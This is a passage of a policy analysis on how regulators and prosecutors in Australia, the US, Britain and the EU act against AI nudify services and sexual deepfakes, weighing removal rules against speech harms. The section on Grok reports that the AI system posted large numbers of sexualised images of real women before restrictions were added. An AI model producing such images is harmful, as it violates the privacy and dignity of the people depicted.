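Although the company was offshore, it had an identifiable operator in a friendly country with its own online safety regulator. An Argentina-based service was a harder test. According to eSafety (2026), the service was receiving nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month when new Australian rules on age-restricted material took effect in March 2026, and it then ignored the regulator's first approach. On 19 May eSafety formally directed it to introduce age checks within 14 days. By June it had withdrawn from Australia along with two associated services, as eSafety announced in *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia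 as regulatory pressure mounts*.

eSafety would have struggled to collect A$49.5 million in Argentina. But it could also have told search engines to stop listing the service, which would have cost it Australian customers anyway. Leaving was probably the cheapest choice. A regulator can use this kind of pressure on any service that makes money from people in its country, wherever the owner lives. The same pressure would not have worked on Rotondo, who wasn't selling anything to Australians.

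eSafety counted seven services, the most widely used in Australia, that had withdrawn or taken steps to comply by mid-2026. This is a real achievement, but it would do little for Joanne. The three services from the British company came back under a new owner with age checks, which may stop a 14-year-old but would not stop the former member of her swimming club. eSafety's own briefing papers state that its codes and standards on unlawful material cannot address systemic abuse of adults' images. The newer rules on age-restricted material only keep children away from explicit content.

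A tool withdrawn from one country also keeps running elsewhere. Australians can still reach it through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country, and people abroad can still upload photographs of Australians. eSafety sensibly withholds the names of the services to avoid advertising them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the blocks work or whether the same owners have opened new sites.

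The visit counts don't measure how many fewer fakes people made. eSafety received 55 reports of digitally altered intimate images in the second half of 2025, up from 25 a year earlier, but most of that period came before the first withdrawal in late November. Figures for the second half of 2026 would be more informative, though with so few reports, even a large change could be partly due to chance.

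San Francisco's city attorney sued nudify operators in civil court. In an interview with Indicator, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, he said eight defendants had received the court papers and two of them had settled. He expected default judgments, which a court gives when a defendant never responds, against at least three more. The city was still trying to deliver the papers to one person.

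Eleven of the sites had shut down, "at least in California". The San Francisco City Attorney's earlier statement, *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, also counted sites that were either offline or no longer accessible in the state. A site therefore counts as a success whether it closes or only blocks Californians. A default judgment may also have little effect on a company with no American assets, although it could help the city persuade an American supplier to stop serving the company.

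### The FTC's letters to 12 companies

In late May 2026, shortly after the American 48-hour rule took effect, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. The FTC (2026) said the companies appeared to be breaking the TAKE IT DOWN Act because they gave victims no way to request removal, and told them to comply immediately or risk civil penalties.

More than six months after the FTC's letters, no lawsuit or penalty against any of the 12 companies appears to be public. The letter's template states that it is not a formal determination that the company broke the law. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asked victims to report platforms that had not acted after 48 hours. The agency did not name the 12 companies, and JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026) had no statement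 from any of them. Some may have added a form or closed quietly, but nobody can check this without their names.

The bigger problem is that the letters only required companies to give victims a way to remove images from the companies' own sites. Many nudify tools give the picture to the user, who posts it elsewhere, so Joanne could send a valid request to the tool that made her picture and there might be nothing on its site to remove. It is also debatable whether a tool that publishes nothing counts as a covered platform under the Act. The FTC was using a removal rule against companies whose main harm happens before anything needs removing. A ban on nudify tools would fit that harm better.

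### Seizing a site whose owners were hidden

The CFAKE case shows that prosecutors can act against a site before publicly naming anyone behind it. The domain had existed for 19 years, since April 2007, and its public registration record listed only a privacy service that concealed the owner. French investigators found about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people on the site, along with 200,000 user accounts, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

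An affidavit attached to the United States District Court's *Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2026) explains how the seizure worked:

1. On 20 February 2026, investigators interviewed one woman shown on the site, who confirmed that the pictures were fake and that she had not consented.
2. They used the site's own terms as evidence that its operators had not asked anyone else for consent either. The terms stated that almost every celebrity picture was fake and invited upset celebrities to get in touch.
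3. On 5 June a judge in New Jersey found probable cause that the two domains had been used for crimes under the TAKE IT DOWN Act.
4. The order went to Verisign, a company in Virginia that manages every address ending in .com. Verisign had to lock both domains and point them to a government server, so visitors saw a seizure notice.

One victim's evidence was enough to act against a site with pictures of thousands of people. The owner did not need to cooperate, and the server could have been anywhere. The warrant came 105 days after her interview, though the investigation had begun earlier with a tip from Italian police.

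American authorities also shared evidence with France, where police arrested a man in Nice on 10 June and seized cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey. French authorities accuse the man, who is 47, of being an administrator of the site. This combination matters because a person who still controls the files can reopen the site under another name. CFAKE's second domain, SOCFAKE.com, led to what appeared to be an identical copy of the site. Someone had registered that domain on 14 May 2025, less than two weeks after MrDeepFakes closed, perhaps as a backup.

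Redirecting a domain leaves the pictures on the server, and anyone who downloaded them still has them. If the owners had used an address managed by a registry outside the United States, American prosecutors would have needed help from the registry's country. CFAKE was also less offshore than it looked, because a company or server in New Jersey was hosting it in about January 2026. Sites that specialise in avoiding the law would presumably choose both their address and their host more carefully.

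### Grok: when everyone knows who is responsible

The company behind the Grok images of January 2026 was already known. X and its sister company xAI, which made Grok, are large businesses with lawyers and offices. The difficulty was scale, as Grok was posting almost 500,000 images a day, many of them sexualised pictures of real women. eSafety received only three complaints of image-based abuse about Grok between 2 and 6 January.

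When eSafety's staff reviewed the three complaints, two of the images were no longer accessible. Staff alerted X to the third, an intimate image, and it was taken down. Another team received 18 complaints about Grok between late November and mid-January, but the material that it could examine did not meet the threshold for the most serious illegal content. The complaint-based system handled these few images adequately but did almost nothing about the rest.

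X changed Grok during what The Record called a worldwide backlash over the images. On 9 January it limited Grok's image generation on X to paying users, and in mid-January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January. The first restriction came before either investigation, and X announced the second before any regulator had made a finding. Bad publicity and the prospect of penalties probably both mattered, but the timing isn't enough to separate their effects.

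eSafety also opened an investigation into Grok in January, in addition to one into X that it had begun in 2025. Both concern sexual material of children, because eSafety's codes do not cover the generation of fake nudes of adults. For most of the women in the pictures, eSafety could therefore only ask for individual images to come down. eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes*, a list that runs to November 2026, names neither X nor Grok.

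A small anonymous site can escape a regulator by hiding, but even a large company that is easy to find can delay a penalty for years by litigating. In February 2023, eSafety issued a notice requiring Twitter, which later became X, to report on how it dealt with child sexual exploitation. X challenged eSafety's use of the notice in court, lost and appealed, according to eSafety's list of legal proceedings. X later admitted that its report did not meet the requirements, and a judge decided the penalty case, Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026), in May 2026. The dispute over this report had taken more than three years.

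### The methods of reach

In each of these cases, the authority needed a connection between the offender and a place where it had power. These connections were Rotondo's holiday, the nudify services' Australian customers and CFAKE's .com address. The methods differ mainly in which connection they need, and some are available only in a criminal investigation.

| Method | Does it need a criminal investigation? | What has to be within reach | How people avoid it |
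|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a user through service records | Not in Australia, where eSafety can demand a user's details | A service that keeps records and answers requests | False details, or services that keep few records |
| Cooperation between states | Yes, for formal requests for evidence or an arrest | An authority abroad that is willing to act | Living in a country that doesn't cooperate |
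| Geoblocking | No | A service that fears penalties or wants to stay in business | A VPN |
| Search removal | No | A search engine with business in the country | Direct links |
| Domain seizure | Yes, in the CFAKE case | The registry that manages the address | A new address under a foreign registry |
| Pressure on hosts | No | A hosting company that answers | Moving to another host |
| Pressure on app stores and payment firms | No | The store or payment firm | Using a website, or cryptocurrency |

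Identifying someone usually takes several steps. Suppose the man blackmailing Joanne used an account with a foreign messaging company. Police would first ask the company to preserve its records, because it might delete them within weeks. They would then request the email address, phone number and IP addresses linked to the account, and ask an internet provider which customer had used one of those IP addresses at the recorded time. The trail could end at any step if he used a VPN or a stolen phone.

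When the companies are in different countries, police can make these requests under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. In the CFAKE case, the Council of Europe's *Domain names publishing nude digital forgeries of famous women seized* credits the treaty's provisions on preserving, producing and seizing electronic evidence. eSafety can't use the treaty's criminal procedures, but it can work with regulators abroad and receive information from police, as it did when Rotondo landed. An Australian court can't impose a civil penalty on someone already convicted for substantially the same conduct, so eSafety and the police have to coordinate when they pursue the same person.

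Geoblocking is the easiest demand for a foreign service to accept, because the service can obey one country's law without changing anything elsewhere. In December 2025, eSafety sent removal notices to X and a fringe site over footage of the Bondi Beach shooting. X blocked the footage in Australia, while the fringe site left it up. The footage was violent rather than intimate, but in Joanne's case the social network could easily respond as X did, and the forum as the fringe site did. A geoblock might be enough for her if everyone she knows lives in one country, but much less useful if she has family abroad.

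Removal from search results works even when a site ignores everyone, because only the search engine has to cooperate. eSafety has more power to order the removal of a whole nudify service that breaks an industry code than of a page showing one woman's picture, which it can only request informally. eSafety cannot ban a service itself, but if the service repeatedly breaks the rules and poses a significant risk, it can ask the Federal Court to prohibit the service from being available in Australia.

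Pressure on suppliers can work faster than a penalty. In August 2025, eSafety formally warned the Portuguese company behind OmeTV, an app that connected strangers by video and had no adequate way to stop adults contacting children. eSafety then wrote to Apple and Google about their own duties under Australian law. Both removed the app from their stores, and the company suspended access from Australia. Nudify tools are vulnerable in similar ways. Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* found that they sell subscriptions or coins and that ten of them had a presence on mainstream platforms in the two weeks after the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed.

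None of the authorities in these cases publicly ordered a payment firm to cut off a nudify service. Such an order could work against tools that depend on card payments, though some would switch to cryptocurrency. It would have made no difference to a hobbyist like Rotondo. Payment records might be more useful as evidence. If the former member paid for the fake of Joanne by card, the nudify company or its payment firm may have his real name, even though the forum does not.

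## What legal challenges and reversals show about lawful speech

The more a service fears a penalty, the more lawful material it may remove. Under the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, a platform risks a penalty of $53,088 for leaving an unlawful picture up, but the Act protects it when it removes a lawful one in good faith.

### Why removal is the cheaper mistake

Suppose a platform receives a request to remove a nude picture of an adult performer and has 48 hours to decide. The sender claims to be the performer and says she never agreed to the picture's publication, but the sender could be a rival or a former partner. The platform can't tell from the picture whether these claims are true.

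Let *p* be the chance that the picture is abusive, *F* the penalty, *q* the chance that leaving an abusive picture up leads to that penalty, and *c* the platform's loss from removing a lawful one. Leaving the picture up costs *pqF* on average and removing it costs (1 − *p*)*c*. Removal is therefore cheaper whenever:

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *qF*)

If the chance of a penalty is 1%, *qF* is about $531. The result then depends on how much the platform values the picture.

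| Loss from removing a lawful picture | Removal is cheaper if the chance of abuse is above |
|---|---|
| $5 | 0.9% |
| $50 | 8.6% |
| $500 | 48.5% |

If deleting a picture loses a social network $5, the network would still save money by deleting it even if it were 99% sure that the request was false. If a moderator's time costs $10 per request, checking would cost more than the $5 the network could lose by deleting the picture. A subscription site that earns money from performers has more reason to investigate.

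The 1% figure is invented, and platforms may come to think the real risk is much lower if the FTC penalises nobody. But the agency's enforcement effort favours removal. The FTC says its complaint website takes reports about platforms that fail to remove images or have no process for requesting removal. British law puts less pressure on a service to remove any single picture, because the duty concerns its systems and the service can reject a report it considers wrong.

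These incentives make wrongful removal likely, but they aren't evidence of how common it is. Before the Act, most platforms left a reported image up while they decided what to do, and X ignored all 25 nudity reports in the 2024 audit. Some of the new pressure will therefore lead platforms to remove abusive images they would otherwise have left up.

### The alert that X treated as an order

A service may also remove lawful speech even when nobody has threatened it with a penalty. This happened in Australia in 2024 in a case about adult cyber-abuse, which eSafety handles under a separate scheme from intimate images. The dates and times below come from the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten* (2026).

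On 29 May 2024, Celine Baumgarten posted a video on X criticising a Melbourne teacher for organising a "Queer Club" at a primary school. She also posted it on Instagram. She named the teacher but did not identify any children. Someone complained to X two days later, and eSafety received a complaint too.

An eSafety investigator concluded that the post did not meet the legal test for adult cyber-abuse because it did not meet the requirement of intent to cause serious harm. She also had no authority to issue removal notices. On 3 June she still sent X a "complaint alert" suggesting that the post might break X's own rules.

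X had one online portal for asking it to check a post against its rules and another for legal requests, and the investigator used the legal one. According to the tribunal that later heard the case, she cited section 7 of the Online Safety Act, which defines adult cyber-abuse, as the legal basis. Instagram left the post up, but X blocked it in Australia 73 minutes after the request and told Baumgarten that it had done so to comply with Australian law.

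Baumgarten applied for a review on 7 June. X restored the post on 10 August, after withholding it for 68 days, and told eSafety that it had withheld it in error. In February 2025 the Administrative Review Tribunal ruled that it could review the alert, and then set eSafety's decision aside. eSafety accepted that the legal conditions for a removal notice had not been met, but appealed against the ruling that the Tribunal could review the alert.

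eSafety argued that users can challenge only a decision to issue a removal notice, and that its investigator had never intended to issue one. On 18 February 2026, all three judges of the Full Federal Court rejected the appeal. They held that her intention did not settle the matter, and that the Tribunal was entitled to look at what the alert conveyed to X. They relied on a 1979 case in which customs officials had revoked a warehouse licence without any legal power to do so. The court in that case had allowed a tribunal to review the decision even though it was invalid.

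The Tribunal's president explained that if eSafety's argument were right, users could challenge a removal when the regulator acted within its powers but not when it exceeded them.

The ruling doesn't ban informal requests. Justice Horan wrote that the result could be different if a message made clear that it imposed no legal requirement, and he was inclined to think eSafety is allowed to send such messages. eSafety welcomed this and said informal notifications reduce the burden on companies and get help to complainants quickly. The ruling could still matter for intimate images, because users have the same right to seek review of removal notices under that scheme.

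The public-law scholar Boughey (2026), in *The Government is not the same as us*, argues that official requests carry more weight than an ordinary person's, and takes X's speed as proof that it read this one as an order. Her view is supported by the fact that X had done nothing about the original complaint for three days. But Instagram's inaction shows that a company can ignore such complaints, and eSafety pointed to other requests that X had not acted on. An alert's force probably depends on who receives it and which form the official uses.

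### What eSafety did differently afterwards

After the Tribunal's ruling, eSafety reworded its template to make clear that an informal notification is not a legal notice. It also made more use of statutory service provider notifications, which it can send only when the material meets the legal threshold. eSafety's figures for adult cyber-abuse show a large change.

| | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | July–Dec 2025 |
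|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal notifications | 216 | 601 | 382 | 219 | 5 |
| Statutory notifications | 1 | 0 | 1 | 44 | 57 |
| Valid complaints that met the legal threshold | 77 | 215 | 154 | 123 | 71 |

The ruling probably caused much of this change, since eSafety links its new procedures to the ruling. But informal notifications had already been falling for two years before the case could have had much effect, so it was not the only cause. The Full Court's judgment came too late to explain any of the figures. eSafety did not give up informal messages in general, since it sent more per month about intimate images in late 2025 than in 2024–25.

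The table also suggests that the Baumgarten alert was not unusual. By June 2025, eSafety had sent 1,418 informal notifications about adult cyber-abuse, but only 569 complaints had met the legal threshold. Some complaints probably led to several notifications, as when the same post appeared on two platforms. Unless that was common, many notifications concerned posts that eSafety had no power to remove. In the second half of 2025 it sent 62 messages of both kinds, slightly fewer than the 71 complaints that met the threshold.

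Informal requests are more worrying if officials can use them against their critics. eSafety's *Information about adult cyber-abuse (ACA) complaints and complaint notifications* shows that 80 of the 1,418 notifications followed complaints from people with government email addresses. Government employees can suffer serious personal abuse too, so this isn't evidence of misuse. The count excludes any officials who complained from private addresses.

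Fewer informal messages mean less interference with lawful speech, but also less help for people whose abuse falls just short of the threshold. Only about 3% of valid complaints met the threshold in the second half of 2025, and eSafety now seems much less likely to contact platforms about the rest.

### The objections to the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Baumgarten got a review because Australian law gives users a right to one. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act gives no equivalent right to a person whose picture is removed. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts this with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which lets users send a counter-notice. The platform then normally restores the material within about two weeks unless the person who complained goes to court. The TAKE IT DOWN Act also does not require platforms to check whether a request is true or who sent it.

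The Act also sets no penalty for false requests, as Techdirt points out. Under copyright law, a person who knowingly sends a false notice can be liable for damages, but that does not always deter people. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) describes a false copyright notice that briefly suppressed a news story about a search-marketing firm. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is more practical. It requires platforms to warn people who frequently send clearly unfounded notices and then stop processing their notices for a time. Such a rule would do little against a single false request but could stop an organised campaign.

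*A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* argues that the removal section may reach more content than the criminal section. To convict someone of publishing an intimate image of an adult, a prosecutor must show that the image was not a matter of public concern, but the removal section has no such test. A newspaper could therefore legally publish an uncensored photograph of a naked protester, and a social network could still receive a request to remove it.

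The duty to look for identical copies raises a different constitutional problem. Federal law requires platforms to report child sexual abuse material they find but does not require them to search for it. Techdirt's contributor has constitutional doubts about the new duty, likely because a search the government compels may count as a government search, which normally requires a warrant. If a court agreed, defendants might be able to get evidence found this way excluded, so the duty could harm prosecutions.

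Critics also worry about who enforces the Act. President Trump said he would use it against unflattering speech about himself, and Techdirt fears that the FTC's current leadership could use it against sexual content posted by LGBTQ people and sex workers. These concerns are predictions about how the Act will be used. The FTC's known warnings about missing removal processes went to nudify services, and it is hard to describe those warnings as a threat to free expression.

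### How good the replies are

Supporters can reply that intimate images are much easier to judge than most speech. eSafety's records support this, since most of the valid complaints it received about intimate images met the legal threshold, while very few of those about adult cyber-abuse did. In 2024–25, more than a third of the adult cyber-abuse complaints concerned defamation or damage to someone's reputation, which a moderator can't judge without finding out what is true.

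However, this reply covers only half of the decision, because a moderator can see that a picture is intimate but not whether the person in it agreed to its publication. Most ordinary posts contain no nudity, so they are at little risk from a good-faith mistake. Wrongful removals will probably fall mainly on consensual adult pornography, sexual art and news pictures that show nudity. People who make a living from sexual images therefore face much more risk than the average user.

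The other main reply is that delay harms victims, because a picture can collect many of its views and copies in the first day or two. Even in its critical article, Techdirt accepts that the removal rules could do a lot of good, because many victims fear that anyone who looks them up will find the images. A lawful picture that is taken down for a week can usually be put back, though this helps less when the picture is time-sensitive news or when a performer loses income while it is down.

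In *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law*, Branum (2025) of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, supports quick and simple reporting but warns that false requests could discredit the whole system. Branum also wants platforms to publish more about how they handle complaints.

Both sides could accept a process in which the platform removes the picture within 48 hours and the person who posted it can then appeal. Platforms can offer this appeal voluntarily, since the Act doesn't forbid it. But they should not pass on the complainant's details, as happens under the DMCA, or the former member of Joanne's club could learn her home address by contesting her request.

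### What American courts have decided so far

Since platforms had to start complying in May 2026, nobody appears to have challenged the Act's removal section in court or published a count of abusive requests. This may mean false requests are rare, or that the people affected don't know why their pictures disappeared. Suing over one deleted picture would also cost far more than most pictures are worth.

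A First Amendment challenge would have a reasonable chance of succeeding. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) explains that American courts usually apply "strict scrutiny" to laws that target speech because of its content. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Courts have said that laws requiring platforms to remove content because of its subject or viewpoint probably fail this test.

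A narrow law on intimate images can survive strict scrutiny. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court applied that standard to the state's offence of sharing intimate images and upheld it. According to Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), the court stressed that the offence required intent and a lack of consent, covered only private speech and exempted protected speech such as journalism. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal section has several of the same limits. Its removal section has fewer, so it is probably easier to challenge in court, although its penalty falls on companies and doesn't include prison.

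Minnesota's newer law shows what can happen without such limits. Since 1 August 2026 it has banned websites and software developers from letting users create realistic images that add an intimate body part to a photo of an identifiable person. Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which cites CBS Minnesota.

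xAI, the company that makes Grok, sued three days before the ban took effect. It argues that the ban has no exception for consent, art, medicine or political parody, and that it covers images nobody ever shares. The legal definition of intimate parts even includes the inner thigh. The legal expert Kathryn Tewson, who is no supporter of Elon Musk, pointed out that Grok would break the law if she asked it to put her in a bikini in her own photograph.

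No court has yet decided whether Minnesota's ban on "nudified" images violates free speech. In September a judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. On 2 October a federal appeals court suspended it while the case continues, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The one-sentence order gave no reasons. xAI says that Grok has strong protections against making such images.

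Adding a consent exception would address Tewson's example but make the law harder to comply with. A company can't easily verify that the person who uploads a photograph to its image generator is the person in it. It could ask for proof of identity, refuse all such requests or accept the user's word. Refusing would be safest but would block some lawful images. Accepting the user's word would let through the former member who claims to have Joanne's permission.

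### What the criminal offences do to speech

Laws against making or keeping an image are harder to defend in American courts than laws against sharing one. The Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Anderegg* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a charge of possessing AI-generated sexual images of minors. The trial judge had found the law unconstitutional as applied to the defendant, relying on a 1969 Supreme Court ruling that protects the private possession of obscene material at home. The appeal did not concern his other charges, which were for producing and distributing the images and for sending sexual material to a child.

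Courts might treat a sexual deepfake of an adult differently, because it depicts a real person whose privacy the law can protect. But someone who makes such an image and never shows it to anyone would have a legal argument that a publisher would not. State laws against privately creating these images, such as Florida's, are therefore more open to challenge than the federal Act, which punishes only publication and threats. A law as broad as South Korea's, which covers watching, would be even harder to defend in the United States.

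Satire is the clearest case of lawful speech that a creation offence could catch. In England and Wales, the offence covers a realistic AI picture of a naked prime minister but not a drawing of one. The artist who made the picture would have to prove a reasonable excuse, and the courts would have to decide whether satire qualifies as one. Artists can avoid that risk by drawing the politician or showing them partly clothed, so the law restricts the form of the satire more than its message. The American offence leaves more room for satire because it excludes both obvious fakes and matters of public concern.

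Vague standards make the risk worse because they let officials choose which jokes to punish. In January 2026, a judge ruled against Hawaii's law on election deepfakes in a case brought by the satirical website Babylon Bee. The Washington Times (2026) reports that she found the law depended on the enforcement agency's own value judgments, which could lead it to discriminate by viewpoint. Offences about intimate images carry less of this risk, because deciding whether a picture shows a naked body leaves much less room for opinion than deciding whether a fake could damage an election.

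The English law on indecent images of children also covers pictures that teenagers exchange willingly. Police usually avoid charging children, but the Australian figures don't separate willing exchanges from abusive ones. The threat of a charge could also deter victims from reporting abuse. A girl whose boyfriend forwards her picture must admit to police that she made it before they can help her, and she may not know that they are unlikely to prosecute her.

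### How to count wrongful removals

The EU's rules should produce the best data on wrongful removal, because platforms must report how many user complaints they receive and how many of their own decisions they reverse. They must also report the outcomes of disputes that go to an independent body, whose decisions aren't binding.

These figures are easy to misread. If a platform removes 10,000 pictures as non-consensual, 200 users complain and it restores 60 of the pictures, it has reversed 30% of the challenged removals but only 0.6% of all removals. The true share of wrongful removals would be 30% if the unchallenged removals were wrong as often as the challenged ones, and 0.6% if they were all correct.

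The true figure in this example is probably nearer the lower end, because a performer who loses income has a strong reason to appeal, while a man who posted his former girlfriend's picture has little reason to draw attention to himself. But some people with a good case give up, and the platform can also restore a picture by mistake. Disputes that reach an outside body are even less typical, since only the most determined users go that far.

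Overall reversal rates also combine intimate images with spam, insults and other removed content. A platform that often mistakes jokes for hate speech could have a high reversal rate even if it handled intimate images perfectly. To judge a removal regime for intimate images, readers would need to know how many images a platform removed as non-consensual and how many of those it restored.

American platforms could publish the same numbers voluntarily. In May 2026 Techdirt asked them to report, ideally by the end of the year, how many requests they had received under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, how many they had rejected and how many removals they had later reversed. The platforms would need to agree on how to count. A teenager's nude selfie, for example, could fall under the Act, the law on child sexual abuse material, copyright law and the platform's own rules, so platforms might count its removal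 only once or up to four times.

Chilling effects are harder to count, but American courts don't require a count. They can strike down a law that is much too broad partly because it may deter people from speaking, even if the person who sues could lawfully be punished. A successful lawsuit is therefore good evidence that a law was badly drafted but weak evidence of how much speech it deterred.

Minnesota's ban offers a rare chance to measure such an effect because it applied for only two months. If the ban made companies more cautious, their image generators should have refused harmless requests, such as those from people who wanted to see themselves in a swimsuit, more often in Minnesota than in neighbouring states during August and September 2026. The difference should have shrunk after 2 October. The companies could check this in their own logs.

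## Which other AI harms the two regimes could govern

Whether either regime could control another AI harm depends more on practical details than on how serious the harm is. A sexual deepfake is a file on a server, so a service can delete it and police can sometimes trace the person who posted it. A scam call in a cloned voice, by contrast, is over before anyone can report it, and the caller may be on another continent.

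### What each regime needs

Removal works only if five conditions hold:

1. There is an identifiable item, such as a picture at a web address.
2. An authority or victim can reach the host, and the host will act.
3. The harm grows while the item stays up.
4. Someone is able to find the item and report it.
5. A moderator or official can judge quickly whether it is illegal.

These conditions multiply, so failing badly on any one of them makes removal ineffective. Suppose people report 40% of abusive images, reviewers judge 90% of those correctly, hosts remove 90% of the ones judged illegal, and half of the harm is still to come when an image is removed. Removal then prevents 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.50, or about 16%, of the total harm. If hosts removed all the images judged illegal, the figure would rise only to 18%, while doubling the reporting rate would raise it to 32%. If all the harm happens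 before anyone can act, removal prevents none of it, however well the other steps work.

The figures are invented, although 40% is close to the share of victims in the ten-country survey who had reported the abuse.

Punishment needs an identifiable person, usable evidence, police with the time and skill to investigate, and a real chance that offenders will be caught. The harm doesn't have to be reversible, since a court can jail a fraudster long after the money has gone. Punishment can also deter people the police never investigate. Criminal law can therefore cover more kinds of harm than removal can, but it usually does less for people who are already victims.

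### What one-hour orders for terrorist content achieved

The EU's rules on terrorist content are a useful comparison because several countries publish results. Since June 2022, national authorities have been able to order a host to remove such content within one hour. Germany's federal police issued 245 of these orders in 2025, and hosts complied with 243 (99.2%), according to the *Transparency Report* (2026) of the Bundesnetzagentur, the regulator that handles fines under the rules.

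Dutch results are similar. WODC's *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026), which the consultancy Ecorys carried out for the government, reports about 330 orders in 2024 and 2025. Hosts met the deadline in almost every case, and the authority imposed no fines.

However, an order is usually the last step. German police normally send a non-binding request first, much as eSafety does. In 2025 they sent 29,792 requests about terrorist and other criminal content, about 122 for every order, and hosts removed the material in 93.2% of cases. When a post looks like terrorist content, the police wait two working days before checking whether it is still up and considering an order, so it can stay up that long before the one-hour deadline starts. The Dutch authority doesn't send such requests, but it must first complete a legal assessment and check with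 police that removal won't disrupt an investigation.

The 99.2% figure also leaves out many of the hardest cases. About 2,000 of the German requests failed, far more than the number of orders. Bundesnetzagentur says police may not issue an order when the content is criminal but not terrorist, or when the host is outside the EU. The Dutch evaluation also found that providers without a European base were relatively hard to reach, so strict deadlines have not solved the offshore problem here either.

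Officials look for terrorist content themselves, so, unlike with image-based abuse, no victim has to find a video and fill in a form. But terrorist content can be hard to judge. Dutch staff drop about three-quarters of the items they flag, because the content is in a legal grey area or is already gone. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, interviewed 62 experts about the rules, and some found the definition of terrorist content unclear. For example, it includes "glorification", which can be hard to distinguish from a radical political opinion.

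The evidence on wrongful removal is mixed. Heise's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026) reports that people in Germany objected to six of the 245 orders, and all six objections succeeded. Dutch evaluators found no sign of systematic over-removal, but nobody had objected to an order, so no court had tested the authority's judgement. FRA warns that some hosts may comply with a voluntary request without assessing the content, because they expect an order to follow. Such requests lack the legal safeguards of orders, so users could face the same problem Baumgarten did on X.

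Little of this shows whether terrorist content online has decreased. The Dutch evaluators had no baseline measurement, and content often moved to other platforms or into closed groups. Countries also use the orders very unevenly. The Dutch authority issued about 20% of all the orders in the EU in 2024 and 2025, which implies a total of roughly 1,650. Germany issued another 727. Ireland issued its first in 2025, and Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation* reports no others that year. A country that copied the one-hour rule without hiring specialists to search for content would probably get very little from it.

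### How other AI harms compare

The tables below apply the conditions to six other harms, with sexual deepfakes for comparison. The ratings are rough judgements about typical cases.

| Harm | Identifiable item | Reachable host | Harm grows while it stays up | Someone can report it in time | Quick to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| AI-generated child abuse material | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
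| Deceptive political deepfakes | Yes | Partly | Until the vote | Yes | Partly |
| AI-run influence campaigns | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Cloned-voice fraud | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| AI-assisted biological attacks | No | No | No | No | Yes |

| Harm | Identifiable person | Usable evidence | Police capacity | Real chance of being caught | Example of a law in force |
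|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Partly | Partly | No | No | TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) |
| AI-generated child abuse material | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Protection of Children Act 1978 (England and Wales) |
| Deceptive political deepfakes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Election deepfake laws in many US states |
| AI-run influence campaigns | No | Partly | Partly | No | National Security Act 2023 (UK) |
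| Cloned-voice fraud | No | Partly | No | No | Fraud Act 2006 (UK) |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (US) |
| AI-assisted biological attacks | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Federal ban on biological weapons (US) |

The acts in the last three rows of the first table are easy to recognize as illegal, but there is nothing that would be useful to remove.

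### Child abuse material

AI-generated child abuse material fits both regimes better than sexual deepfakes of adults do. A moderator doesn't have to work out whether the person in the picture consented, because a child can't. Hotlines and police forces already look for this material, and platforms share hashes of known images. The main gap is that newly generated images aren't in those shared hash lists yet.

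Punishment is also more practical. In most countries possession is a crime, so the evidence stays on the offender's computer. Sentences can be heavy, and the Iowa man received 15 years. The August 2026 appeal ruling showed that American law is less settled on wholly synthetic images kept at home. Police everywhere could be overstretched if they have to check thousands of generated pictures for a real child who needs help.

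Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it an offence to possess, make or supply an AI model optimised to make child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Police could therefore act if they found such a model on a laptop that held no images. An internet company that unknowingly stores a model for a user is not liable if it removes it promptly once it knows. The offence therefore combines both regimes, since the threat of prosecution also gives hosts a reason to remove the model.

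### Political deepfakes and influence campaigns

Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin on Facebook showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Facebook's owner, Meta, took it down, and she won. Few political deepfakes are easier to judge, because anyone could check whether she had withdrawn. A clip that makes a politician sound drunk or corrupt is harder to judge, and it may be satire.

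The timing also differs, because a picture of Joanne can hurt her for years, while a fake about an election does most of its damage before the polls close. If someone posted a fake video the evening before the vote, a platform could meet a 48-hour deadline and still leave the video up until after the polls closed. A much shorter deadline would make officials or platforms decide within minutes what people may see about a candidate just before a vote, when a mistake would matter most.

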